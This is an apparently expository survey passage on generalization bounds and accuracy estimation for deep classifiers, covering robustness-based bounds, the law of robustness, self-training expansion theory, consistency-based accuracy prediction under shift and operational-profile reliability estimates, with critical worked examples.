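Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues (2026), in *Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Deep Learning Models*, bring stability back into the region-wise approach. They argue that much of the looseness in existing bounds comes from the robustness term, especially with 0-1 loss, because these bounds ignore how the term varies between regions. They note that people often blame vacuous bounds on the uncertainty term instead. Their bound scales the robustness term by the numbers of stable and unstable samples in each region. On networks trained on ImageNet, they report bounds consistently below 1, tighter than those of existing methods and close to the measured performance of a range of robust networks.

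The idea addresses a weakness of the worst-case bound, which applies the full penalty to every mixed cell. In the ResNet18 test, this penalized nearly every training image. But with 10,000 cells on ImageNet, the simpler version of the bound exceeds 1 even without a robustness term, so a better robustness term can give a useful result only with fewer cells or a smaller uncertainty term.

The size of the neighbourhoods relative to the cells determines what can be proved by counting stable training samples. If the neighbourhood of a stable sample covers its whole cell, the prediction is constant there, and the certificate calculation above applies. If the neighbourhoods are much smaller than the cells, stability at the training samples may give no information about the rest of the cell.

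Suppose a classifier for the threshold example gives the correct label within 10⁻⁹ of each of 10,000 training inputs and the wrong label almost everywhere else. At a radius of 10⁻¹⁰, practically every training input is stable and correctly classified. Yet the correct stretches cover at most 0.00002 of the unit interval, so the error rate on new inputs is above 99.99%. A bound that counted only unstable training samples at this radius would be barely larger than the uncertainty term. Fresh labelled samples would reveal the high error rate, but they would also allow a plain held-out bound.

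This classifier and the memorising one are useful tests of any bound computed from training samples. A valid bound must be close to 1 or higher for both. The average-loss and average-variation bounds pass when computed with the true values of L_i, which are close to 1 for both classifiers.

### What regions add to a held-out test

A plain held-out bound limits the overall error rate but doesn't show where the errors are. In the threshold example, the overall error rate is 0.05, but it is 0.40 for inputs from 0.475 to 0.525 and 0.50 for inputs from 0.875 to 0.925. An operator who knew this could send inputs from those two regions, a tenth of the total, to a person. That would remove 0.045 of the 0.05 error rate. Local certificates alone would not have identified the region around 0.90, where the predictions are stable and wrong.

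Than and Phan observe that the errors of ImageNet networks also tend to concentrate in particular regions. They measure how far these regions coincide with the well-populated ones by a quantity they call alignment:

Σ L_i·√(N_i/n).

Lower alignment is better. Across six networks, its correlation with test error was 0.986, and the paper proposes using it to choose between models. The evidence for this use is weak, because the alignment values and the published test errors come from the same labelled validation images. Alignment was between 10 and 12 times the test error for all six networks, so it ranked them almost as the error rate would. Anyone with the labels needed to compute alignment can compare the error rates directly.

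Separate error rates for each region are more informative, and one can bound them if the regions are large enough and are fixed before anyone looks at the results. If 50,000 validation images divide evenly among 20 regions, each region has 2,500, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.039 for all 20 error rates at once with 99% confidence. With 200 regions, the margin is 0.14. With 10,000 regions of five images each, it exceeds 1, so a partition as fine as the one in the ResNet18 test can't support a separate guarantee for each region.

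## Distance to the decision boundary and model size

A bound that treats the trained classifier as fixed before the sample arrived fails for a classifier that memorises its training set. One remedy is to bound the generalisation gap for every classifier that training could have produced. If there are |F| of them, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none has a gap above

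√((ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

A network with p parameters stored as 32-bit numbers is one of at most 2^(32p) classifiers, so ln|F| is about 22p. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this bound is below 1 only for networks with fewer than about 4,500 parameters. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) cites a proof that a tighter derivation can't make such bounds useful for deep networks, because any fixed set of possible networks includes some that memorise random noise. A useful bound has to exclude some classifiers, for example those whose decision boundary runs close to most inputs.

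### Class stability and isoperimetry

von Berg and colleagues base their bound on class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary:

S(f) = E[ρ(f, x)].

It is 0.25 in the threshold example. The perfect classifier has three boundaries and a class stability of only 0.174.

The bound also assumes isoperimetry, which keeps slowly varying functions close to their average on nearly all inputs. For some constant c, every bounded function g with Lipschitz constant L has to satisfy

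P(|g(x) − E[g]| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where d is the input dimension. The uniform distribution on a sphere has this property. Whether photographs do is an open question.

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) used this assumption to work out how many functions are needed to fit random labels. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant L takes the value 1 at some inputs and −1 at others. By isoperimetry, one of these two groups of inputs has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that the function matches n random labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. With |F| functions, the chance that any of them matches is at most |F|·exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless ln|F| is at least about nd/L².

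A classifier jumps between classes, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. von Berg and colleagues use class stability in place of 1/L. They bound the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best classifier in a class can match random labels. It is 1 if the class can match every labelling and close to 0 if no classifier does much better than chance. With 0-1 loss, the generalisation gap is at most this complexity plus √(2 ln(2/δ)/n). If every classifier in the class has stability above S, and ln|F| is at least n, the complexity is at most

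K·max{ 1/√n, (1/S)·√(c·ln|F|/(nd)), 2·exp(−dS²/(8c)) }

under mild conditions on the input space and the decision regions. K is a constant whose value the theorem doesn't give. The middle term is the usual √(ln|F|/n) multiplied by √(c/d)/S, so stability improves the bound once S exceeds √(c/d), apart from constants. The last term covers inputs that are much closer to the boundary than average.

To apply the theorem to a trained network, one must choose S in advance and then show that the network's stability exceeds S. Showing this requires lower bounds on the distances, such as certified radii on fresh inputs, but no labels. Even then, the result can't be evaluated numerically, because K is unspecified and c is unknown for real images.

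### Why stable fitting takes about n × d parameters

The law of robustness for classifiers follows from this bound. Suppose the best classifier in the class has an error rate R* of at least ε, perhaps because some labels are random. For large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier with a training error of at most R* − ε satisfies

S(f) < max{ (3K/ε)·√(c·ln|F|/(nd)), √((8c/d)·ln(6K/ε)) }.

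ln|F| is roughly proportional to the number of parameters p. If p is about n, both terms are of order √(c/d), which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10 when c = 1. The classifier must therefore be unstable. For the limit to reach order 1, p has to be of order nd, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10.

Bubeck and Sellke show that their regression version of the law is nearly the best possible. Random training inputs on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so placing a smooth bump at each input can fit any labels while keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded. Storing n inputs of dimension d and their labels takes n(d + 1) numbers.

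This construction also shows that high stability can be useless. Almost all new inputs are far from every bump, so the function is 0 there and the resulting classifier gives them the same class. Isoperimetry makes this imbalance unavoidable when stability is high. The signed distance to the boundary is positive for one class and negative for the other. If the inputs fill a convex region, this signed distance has Lipschitz constant 1, so it rarely differs from its mean by more than a few multiples of √(c/d). A classifier that gives each class half of the inputs therefore has a class stability of at most about 3.5√(c/d). A classifier with a class stability of 5√(c/d) must give about 99% of inputs the same class.

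A classifier can be both stable and useful if the data form several separate clusters, each satisfying isoperimetry. Von Berg and colleagues say their framework extends to such mixtures. The classifier can give each cluster its own class, and instability comes only from fitting examples whose labels disagree with the rest of their cluster. If there are no such examples, the law may not apply. For example, a linear classifier with d + 1 parameters can separate two distant clusters with high stability and zero error, so the condition R* ≥ ε fails.

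### Score margins for infinite classes

A model class with real-valued parameters is infinite, so the usual approach is to cover the parameter space with a fine grid. This works if similar parameters give similar predictions, which high class stability doesn't guarantee. For example, the scores 0.001·tanh(x) and −0.001·tanh(x) have nearly the same parameter and the same boundary at x = 0, but they have opposite signs, and so give opposite predictions, everywhere else.

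von Berg and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, normalised co-stability. For a score g whose sign gives the class, this is

E[|g(x)|] / L(g),

where L(g) is the Lipschitz constant of g. It equals the average radius that a global Lipschitz certificate would give, so it can't exceed class stability. The resulting bound has the same form as before, with extra terms for the grid, and the law again calls for about nd parameters.

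In the threshold example with score x − 0.50, class stability and normalised co-stability are both 0.25. In the earlier variant, where the slope rises to 10 beyond 0.90, class stability stays at 0.25 but normalised co-stability falls to 0.03. Low normalised co-stability may therefore reflect a score that is steep far from the boundary.

### The experiments

von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons on MNIST and CIFAR-10, as well as convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All the networks they compared reached at least 99% training accuracy. Class stability generally rose with width and then levelled off, and on CIFAR-10 it followed the same trend as test accuracy. Standard measures based on the size of the weights didn't track test accuracy as well. Stability also rose with width in MNIST networks whose neurons output only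 0 or 1, so the result doesn't seem to depend on smooth scores.

These results support a link between size and stability, but they don't test the predicted threshold. The smallest eight-layer network in the CIFAR-10 comparison had 256 neurons per layer, or about 1.2 million parameters, already 25 times the number of training images. The largest had about 36 million, less than a quarter of nd. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was around 50%, so any valid bound on the error rate of these networks must be about 0.5 or higher.

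The stability values are also uncertain. For each test input, von Berg and colleagues recorded the smallest successful change found by any of several attacks, or 2.0 if all of them failed. They call the results conservative lower bounds because of this cap, but attacks can also overestimate the distance to the decision boundary.

Two further tests show that width alone doesn't determine stability. With eight layers on MNIST, stability at first fell as the networks got wider. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% training accuracy, while the widest needed two. Longer training tends to increase margins. When every network was trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout. In a test with synthetic, normally distributed data, von Berg and colleagues increased the variance, which weakens isoperimetry. Stability then no longer rose steadily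 with width, and it fell for the widest networks.

### What a parameter count means in practice

The law gives a necessary condition for fitting noisy labels stably, but having nd parameters doesn't guarantee that a network will be stable. Adding neurons with zero weights, for example, enlarges a network without changing its predictions or its stability. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) makes a similar point precise for regression with ReLUs and other piecewise-linear neurons. Its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant depends on the number of distinct hyperplanes at which the network's slope changes, so redundant neurons don't weaken the bound.

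Shmalo's result also removes a restriction on the size of the weights, but its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Three-layer networks need some restriction, because Bubeck and Sellke show by construction that they can violate the law of robustness with enormous weights. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends robustness laws to other data distributions, but only for networks with bounded weights.

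Turning the law into a parameter count for real data requires an effective dimension, because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke predict that robust networks for MNIST need 1 to 10 million parameters, though they call such figures highly speculative. In earlier experiments by other researchers, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million.

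For ImageNet, they predict 10 to 100 billion parameters, assuming an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. They also mention a published estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension. With their figure of 14 million images, that would give only about 560 million parameters. The largest LipNeXt networks have 1 to 2 billion parameters, which would be enough under the second estimate but not the first.

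Bubeck and Sellke also point out that the law doesn't apply if training stops before the network starts to fit the noise. Training a large network and compressing it into a small one doesn't avoid the law, because the small network still has too few parameters.

### Bounds from local Lipschitz constants

Other bounds use how quickly a trained network's output changes near each input. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, use the fact that many ReLUs are inactive at any given input. They measure how far the inactive neurons are from switching on. Within that distance, deleting those neurons from the weight matrices doesn't change the output, and the smaller matrices have smaller norms. This typically gives a Lipschitz constant two to three times lower than the global one, and so a larger certified radius.

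For the bound on expected loss, they use the corresponding sensitivity to changes in the weights, which they measure on m labelled training examples and m unlabelled ones. The bound assumes a Lipschitz loss and bounded inputs and weights. Apart from constants, it is the training loss plus

√((ln N + ln(2/α)) / (2m)) + (local sensitivity)/m,

where α is the failure probability and N is the number of classifiers needed to cover the whole class at resolution 1/m. The local measurements improve only the last term. With p parameters, N is at least m^p. If the unstated constant is 1, the square root is below 1 on MNIST's 60,000 images only for networks with fewer than about 11,000 parameters. For larger networks, the bound on the error rate is vacuous however smooth the trained network is.

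Hou, Kassraie and colleagues (2023), in *Instance-Dependent Generalization Bounds via Optimal Transport*, avoid counting parameters by using the network's Lipschitz constant L_i in each cell of a partition. As Than and colleagues state it, the bound adds

γ·L_ℓ·Σ (N_i/n)·max{1, L_i}

to the training loss, along with terms for the finite sample. Here γ is the largest cell diameter and L_ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, so the 0-1 loss doesn't qualify. Than and colleagues object that one of the sampling terms still contains the network's global Lipschitz constant. Another is √(K/n), where K is the number of cells.

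Hou and colleagues describe the values they computed for neural networks as "meaningful", but their bound can't be small if the cells have to cover every possible image. On CIFAR-10, √(K/n) is below 1 only if there are fewer than 50,000 cells. With pixel values from 0 to 1, at least one of those cells must then have a diameter above 26, which makes the bound vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1 with L_ℓ = 1. The bound can therefore be useful only if the data occupy a much smaller region, and Hou and colleagues have a version for data on low-dimensional surfaces.

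### A bound for smoothed majority votes

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) bounds the error of a vote over random changes to both the input and the network's weights. It uses the PAC-Bayes method, which starts from a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before the data arrive. The bound grows with the distance between the prior and the distribution after training. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ and a prior centred at zero, this distance is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ².

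The quantities measured on the trained network are the weight norms and the share of training examples on which the vote is wrong, or correct by too small a margin. The theorem assumes independent examples and inputs of bounded length, but not isoperimetry. It also holds when an attacker changes each input within a certified radius, which depends on σ and on how decisive the vote is.

The proof needs σ to be small enough that the noise barely changes the network's scores. For a network with three layers of 500 neurons, spectral norms of 1, inputs of length up to 10 and a required margin of 1, the formula gives a σ of about 0.000002. With 60,000 training examples, the bound on the error rate is above 10,000. Even with the largest margin such a network could produce, the bound would be above 700. The certified radius is only about 0.000003 when the top class receives 99% of the votes.

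Jin and colleagues conclude from the formula that smaller spectral norms improve both the bound and the radius. They add a training penalty that reduces these norms and report modestly larger certified radii on four image datasets, including ImageNet. They choose σ by how much accuracy loss they will accept, about 2% on MNIST and about 5% on the other datasets. The certified radii they report therefore don't come with the theorem's bound on expected loss.

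## Estimating error from consistency on unlabelled data

One can measure the unstable fraction on unlabelled inputs, which are usually much cheaper than labelled ones. But this fraction doesn't determine the error rate, since a constant classifier has no unstable inputs however often it is wrong.

Closing this gap requires an assumption that connects inputs of the same class, and some information about which class is which. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) supply both in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. In self-training, an existing classifier labels a large set of inputs, and a new classifier learns from those labels. The new classifier is often more accurate than the old one, and Wei and colleagues use stability to explain why.

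### Expansion, separation and an initial labeller

The neighbourhood of an input x here contains every point within distance r of x or of a transformed version of x, such as a cropped image. Two inputs are linked if their neighbourhoods overlap. If two linked inputs are both stable, the classifier assigns them the same class, because each shares its predicted class with every point in the overlap.

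The theorem has three conditions:

- **Expansion.** Take any set V that makes up at most a share ā of class i. The inputs of class i linked to V, written N(V), must have at least c̄ times its probability, up to the whole class: Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c̄·Pᵢ(V), 1}, with c̄ > 3.
- **Separation.** The true labelling must itself be almost stable, with an unstable fraction of at most μ. If the classes are r-separated, μ can be zero.
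- **An initial labeller.** The existing classifier must be wrong on at most a share ā of each class, with ā < 1/3. This is stricter than beating chance. With ten classes, a labeller that is right 40% of the time beats chance easily but doesn't qualify.

Expansion is a property of the whole distribution and is rarely visible in a sample. Suppose a class follows a normal distribution in d dimensions with variance 1/d in each coordinate. Wei and colleagues calculated that at r = 3/(2√d), every set containing up to 16% of the class expands at least sixfold. For d = 1,000, inputs are linked if they are less than about 0.09 apart. Two random examples are typically 1.4 apart, so a dataset of any practical size would contain no linked pairs.

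### The bound on error

Let e be the initial labeller's error rate, D the probability that the new classifier disagrees with it, and U the new classifier's unstable fraction. With c = min{1/ā, c̄}, Wei and colleagues prove that

error of the new classifier ≤ ((c + 1)/(c − 1))·D + (2c/(c − 1))·U − e.

A classifier that minimises the right-hand side does at least as well there as the true labelling, for which D = e and U ≤ μ. Its error is therefore at most

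(2/(c − 1))·e + (2c/(c − 1))·μ.

Suppose the initial labeller is wrong on 10% of each class and c = 6. If the new classifier disagrees with it on 10% of inputs and is unstable on 1%, its error is at most 1.4 × 0.10 + 2.4 × 0.01 − 0.10 = 0.064. If it is unstable on 5%, the bound is 0.16, which is higher than the initial labeller's error of 0.10. A constant classifier has U = 0, but with two equally common classes it disagrees with the initial labeller half the time, so its bound is 0.60, above its true error of 0.50.

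The proof is short if the new classifier is stable everywhere and D = e. Within one class:

1. Let v be the probability of the inputs that both classifiers get wrong. By expansion, the inputs linked to them have probability at least cv. The initial labeller is wrong on at most e of these, so it is right on at least cv − e.
2. The new classifier gives each linked input the same wrong class as its partner. It therefore disagrees with the initial labeller on all of the cv − e.
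3. It also disagrees on the e − v inputs where only the initial labeller is wrong. The total disagreement is at least (c − 1)v. Since it equals e, v is at most e/(c − 1).
4. At most v of the disagreement is left for inputs where the initial labeller is right. The new classifier's error is therefore at most 2v, or 2e/(c − 1).

Unstable inputs can break links, and the term with U pays for that.

Unlabelled data are enough to measure D and estimate or bound U, but not to find e or c. Because the formula subtracts e, overestimating e makes the bound too low. A labelled sample good enough to estimate e would also give a direct held-out bound on the new classifier's error.

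The formula gives a more direct link between stability and error if the "new" classifier is the initial labeller itself. Then D = 0, and the inequality rearranges to

e ≤ (c/(c − 1))·U.

With c = 6, a classifier's error is at most 1.2 times its unstable fraction. This is because any set of mistakes is linked to many correctly classified inputs, and at least one input in each linked pair of a mistake and a correct input must be unstable. The bound assumes that the classifier is wrong on less than a third of each class, but it does not require an estimate of e. This assumption rules out the constant classifier, which is wrong on every input outside one class.

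Without labels, stability can at best recover the grouping of the inputs. Wei and colleagues consider a classifier that is as stable as possible while giving every class a large enough share of the inputs. They prove that if sets of up to half a class expand by a factor c > 1, and even the smallest true class is large compared with μ, the classifier's error is at most max{c/(c − 1), 2}·μ, up to a permutation of the class names.

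### Isolated clusters

Expansion fails if part of a class is cut off from the rest. A classifier can then mislabel that whole cluster and remain stable on it, because no correctly classified input of that class is linked to it. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) point out in their survey *Self-Training* that the usual assumption in this field is weaker. Inputs in the same cluster are assumed to probably share a class, which allows a class to consist of several clusters.

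In the threshold example, the inputs from 0.90 to 0.93 form an isolated cluster with label 0. The nearest other inputs with that label are 0.38 away. At radius 0.005, the unstable fraction is 0.01, so with c = 6 the error could be at most 0.012, but the actual error is 0.05.

Larger neighbourhoods, for example from stronger transformations, improve expansion but worsen separation. Linking the isolated stretch to the rest of its class would take a radius of about 0.19, and at that radius even the true labelling is unstable on 67% of inputs.

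### Testing the assumption

A sample can't show expansion directly, so Wei and colleagues tested it on images from BigGAN, a generator that can produce as many neighbours as needed. They trained a classifier on ten broad categories, such as dogs and trucks, and it misclassified 6.26% of validation images. For 200 generated images per category, they searched the generator's output for a similar image that the classifier got wrong. They found one within a Euclidean distance of 19.765 for 20% of the images.

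The set of mistakes thus expanded by a factor of about 3.2, just above the required 3. But the theorem requires every sufficiently small subset of a class to expand, and this experiment tested only one set. An isolated cluster containing a tenth of the mistakes would hardly have changed the result. Wei and colleagues also relied on looking at the images to confirm that neighbours still showed the same kind of object.

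Self-training with a penalty for instability then raised the accuracy from 93.74% to 95.69%. A separate test used six pairs of datasets, with the initial labeller trained on one dataset and the unlabelled images taken from the other. Adding the penalty to self-training improved accuracy on every pair, by 0.3 to 19.1 points. On one pair, the initial labeller was right on only 35.8% of the new images. Self-training still reached 41.7% accuracy with the penalty, compared with 38.3% without it, although the theorem doesn't apply to such a poor labeller.

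In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) relax the stability requirement by allowing a small share of an input's neighbours to have a different predicted class. In exchange, they require expansion to hold even after a small share of the links is removed.

They also show that a finite sample can be enough to estimate expansion, because the proof only needs expansion for sets that a classifier of the chosen type could produce. They tried this on film reviews. The initial labeller was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", and negative if it occurred less often. The new classifier was a linear model on top of a pretrained text encoder, and neighbours were paraphrases generated by language models.

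| Reviews | Error of the rule | Bound for the new classifier | Its actual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative, rule applies | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive, rule applies | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Negative, rule doesn't apply | – | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Positive, rule doesn't apply | – | 0.33 | 0.29 |

All four bounds hold. They correctly predict an improvement on negative reviews and allow for the slight deterioration on positive ones. However, Lang and colleagues needed true labels to measure expansion and the rule's error. They also couldn't compute the lowest expansion over all the relevant sets, so they used the lowest value among classifiers trained on different samples. The true minimum may be lower, in which case the computed bounds are too optimistic.

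### Predicting accuracy on shifted data

We can still bound a classifier's error on test data from a different distribution if the shift is a known transformation that preserves the true label, such as a rotation. If the classifier is wrong on a rotated image, either it was wrong on the original or the rotation changed its prediction. The error on rotated images is at most the error on the originals plus the share of predictions that change. *LieAugmenter* (2025) proves a related bound that also covers transformations that change the label in a known way.

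When the shift is unknown, researchers have mostly looked for correlations. The largest study is by Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), first titled *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness* and later retitled to include "Neighborhood Invariance". They made ten altered copies of each test input, recorded the share that the model assigned to the most common predicted class, and averaged this share over the test set. They did this for 3,222 models and more than 100 pairs of training and test domains, with data including photographs, digits, product reviews in ten categories, and sentence pairs from ten genres.

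The table compares this score with average thresholded confidence, a method based on the model's confidence. This method chooses a threshold so that the share of labelled validation inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on them. The share of new inputs above the threshold is then the estimated accuracy. R² measures how well the predicted accuracies match the real ones, and Kendall's τ measures how well a score ranks the models (1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relationship). The RoBERTa models were pretrained, while the smaller convolutional networks started from random weights.

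| Task and models | How the copies were made | R², consistency | R², confidence | τ, consistency | τ, confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | Random mix of standard edits | 0.892 | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.542 |
| Images | Flips and crops | 0.361 | 0.629 | 0.202 | 0.542 |
| Images | Erased patches | 0.303 | 0.629 | 0.205 | 0.542 |
| Reviews, convolutional | Corrupted and reconstructed text | 0.662 | 0.528 | 0.677 | 0.507 |
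| Reviews, RoBERTa | Corrupted and reconstructed text | 0.972 | 0.863 | 0.832 | 0.698 |
| Sentence pairs, convolutional | Simple word edits | 0.577 | 0.382 | 0.581 | 0.433 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | Simple word edits | 0.941 | 0.718 | 0.789 | 0.570 |

For images, the choice of neighbourhood mattered more than the choice between consistency and confidence. On MedNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from clinical notes, R² for the convolutional networks never exceeded 0.213, whichever edits Ng and colleagues used. For RoBERTa, R² reached 0.739 with consistency, about the same as with confidence (0.734).

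The R² comparison is also biased towards consistency. Ng and colleagues converted consistency scores to accuracies by fitting a straight line to other models' scores and accuracies on the same test domain. This requires labels from that domain, which the confidence method didn't receive. The τ values don't have this problem, since ranking models by consistency needs no labels. But the models varied unusually widely in accuracy, which makes them easier to rank. Ng and colleagues trained many of the text models on partly randomised labels because the range of accuracies was otherwise too narrow.

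Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) found similar correlations among 150 published ImageNet models in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*. They rotated each image by 90°, 180° and 270°. Each rotation scored zero if it changed the predicted class, and otherwise the geometric mean of the model's confidences before and after rotation. Across models, the average score correlated with logit-transformed accuracy at about 0.91 or higher on the ordinary validation set and on shifted sets such as sketches and artistic renditions. For 90 CIFAR-10 models, the correlation was above 0.90 on all three test sets.

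Part of this success comes from including confidence in the score. When Deng and colleagues scored only whether the predicted class stayed the same, the correlation on shifted data was weaker. They also warn that networks designed to ignore rotation may not follow the trend. Such a network would give the same prediction however an image was rotated, even if that prediction was wrong.

### Consistency compared with confidence

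More recent work is less encouraging. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) ask whether measuring stability is worth the extra computation. They apply six mild perturbations to each image, including a 2° rotation, slight noise and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of the share of perturbations that leave the predicted class the same and a measure of how little the confidence changes.

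Kalita and Singh first tested whether the consistency score could separate right from wrong predictions on ordinary images. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, a correct prediction scored higher than a wrong one 81.9% of the time. Plain confidence ranked the correct prediction higher 87.6% of the time, with a small fraction of the computation. They explain this with the inequality behind Lipschitz certificates, by which a change to the image can flip the class only if it moves the class scores enough to overcome the margin over the runner-up. The clean image already gives the margin. The movement could add information if, at the same margin, the class scores moved more for wrong predictions than for right ones, but they hardly did. Movement separated the two only 51.5% of the time, where 50% is chance.

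They estimated accuracy under shift on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using the same confidence-threshold method as Ng and colleagues. The estimates were off by an average of 4.9 points with confidence and 12.4 points with the consistency score, so consistency is a poor substitute for confidence in at least one standard method. This doesn't contradict the correlations above, because Ng and colleagues compared many models of very different quality and fitted their line with labels from the test domain.

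When noise had made the networks overconfident, consistency separated right from wrong predictions better than the margin did, by 5 to 11 points on four kinds of noise from a standard set of corruptions. Blurring the image was the most useful single test, since a prediction that changes when blurring removes some of the noise probably depended on the noise. But combining consistency with confidence gave a clear gain only after training on labelled noisy images. After training on other kinds of corruption, the gain on noisy images was 0.2 points.

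*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that every estimate based only on the evaluated model's own outputs becomes less reliable under distribution shift, and adds a second, general-purpose model as a check. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), however, cites neighbourhood invariance as a measure that works on shifted data where others fail.

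Kalita and Singh also obtain a guarantee from unlabelled images, but it limits how often predictions flip. On a calibration set, they measure how far the six changes move each image's scores and use this to set a threshold on the margin. If a new image comes from the same distribution, the probability that its margin exceeds the threshold and its prediction still flips is at most a chosen level. At a level of 5%, the rule certified 23.2% of images, and in each of 84 runs, at most 0.3% of images were certified and still flipped. Predictions were right for 98.9% of certified images and 82.6% of the rest, but the guarantee doesn't cover that difference.

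Consistency can be much higher than accuracy, as it was on OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans in four classes. A ResNet-18 with a newly trained final layer kept its prediction under 91.3% of the changes but classified only 62.9% of the test images correctly. Its consistency score exceeded its accuracy by 12.8 points on validation images and by 30.1 points on test images. Subtracting the validation gap from the test consistency score would therefore have overestimated test accuracy by 17 points.

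A change in class frequencies caused part of the gap. Drusen, deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training and validation images but a quarter of the test images, and the network classified only 12% of them correctly. Its wrong predictions for these scans were as stable as its other predictions. Correcting the outputs for the true class frequencies reduced the average gap over 33 runs from 26.4 to 16.2 points, but using frequencies estimated from unlabelled images reduced it only to 22.4 points. Wei and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this network because it requires an error rate below one third in every class, and the network misclassified 88% of the drusen images.

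## Estimating the failure rate in use

The retinal scans show that a classifier's error rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs that a system receives in use its operational profile. In the threshold example, the error rate is 0.40 for inputs from 0.475 to 0.525, 0.50 for inputs from 0.875 to 0.925, and about 0.006 elsewhere. If inputs are evenly spread, the first two ranges each contain 5% of them and the overall error rate is 0.05. If each contained 20%, the overall error rate would be 0.18, even though the classifier, the true labels and every certificate would be the same.

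Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine the operational profile with local tests of the classifier. They divide the input space into m cells and write the probability of misclassification per input as

λ = Σ pᵢ·λᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The formula is exact for any partition. The difficulty is in estimating its terms.

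### Four steps on the unit square

The worked example comes from a challenge that Siemens Mobility set. Each input is a point in the unit square, and the two classes could stand for red and green traffic lights.

1. **Divide the inputs into cells.** The smallest distance between two observed points with different labels is 0.004013. Zhao and colleagues choose square cells with sides of 0.004, slightly less than this distance, which gives a grid of 250 by 250. No cell can then contain two observed points with different labels.
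2. **Estimate the profile.** Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on each of the n observed points Xⱼ and averages the bumps. In two dimensions, the density at x is (1/(nh²))·Σ K((x − Xⱼ)/h), where K is the shape of the bump and the bandwidth h, here 0.2, sets its width. Multiplying the density at a cell's centre by the cell's area, 0.000016, gives pᵢ. Refitting the density to random resamples of the data gives the variance of pᵢ.
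3. **Estimate the misclassification rate in each cell.** This requires a true label. If a cell contains labelled points, their label applies to the whole cell. If a cell is empty, the classifier labels random points in it, and the most common prediction becomes the "true" label. If later data put both labels in one cell, λᵢ is set to 1 as a precaution. In the other cells, λᵢ is the share of random points whose prediction differs from the cell's label.
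4. **Add up the cells.** The estimate of λ is the sum of the products of the estimated pᵢ and λᵢ. If all these estimates are independent, the variance of λ is

Var(λ) = Σ [λᵢ²·Var(pᵢ) + pᵢ²·Var(λᵢ) + Var(pᵢ)·Var(λᵢ)].

An upper bound with 97.5% confidence is the estimate plus 1.96·√Var(λ).

Zhao and colleagues applied these steps to the challenge data and to two other synthetic datasets. The values in the last column below are calculated from the formula, using their rounded variances.

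| Data | Test error | Estimated λ | Published upper bound | Upper bound from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% | about 0.9% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% | about 1.6% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% | about 0.8% |

The published bounds add 1.96 times the reported variance, although the formula uses the standard deviation. Either the bounds are too low or the variance column contains standard deviations.

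In the first two rows, even the larger bound is well below the test error. The model assumes that the data are a random sample from the operational profile. If the test data are too, the test error directly estimates the same λ. The gap between the bound and the test error is largest for the sparse data, which leave the most cells empty. The labels of the empty cells are therefore a more likely cause of the gap than the network's robustness, which is Zhao and colleagues' explanation.

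### Labels taken from the classifier itself

When a vote among the classifier's predictions sets the label of an empty cell, the estimate of λ leaves out any error that the classifier makes consistently throughout the cell. Suppose we divide the threshold example into 250 cells of width 0.004. The decision boundary at 0.50 falls on a cell edge, so the prediction is constant in every cell. If all the cells were empty, the vote would agree with every prediction, and the estimated λ would be 0 instead of the true value of 0.05.

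Labelled data correct this only in cells that contain labelled inputs. With 100 labelled inputs, a given cell has a 33% chance of containing at least one, so the estimate averages about 0.017. The error rate on the same 100 inputs would average 0.05, provided the classifier was not trained on them.

If all the random points in a cell receive the same class, both λᵢ and its estimated variance are 0, even if that class is wrong.

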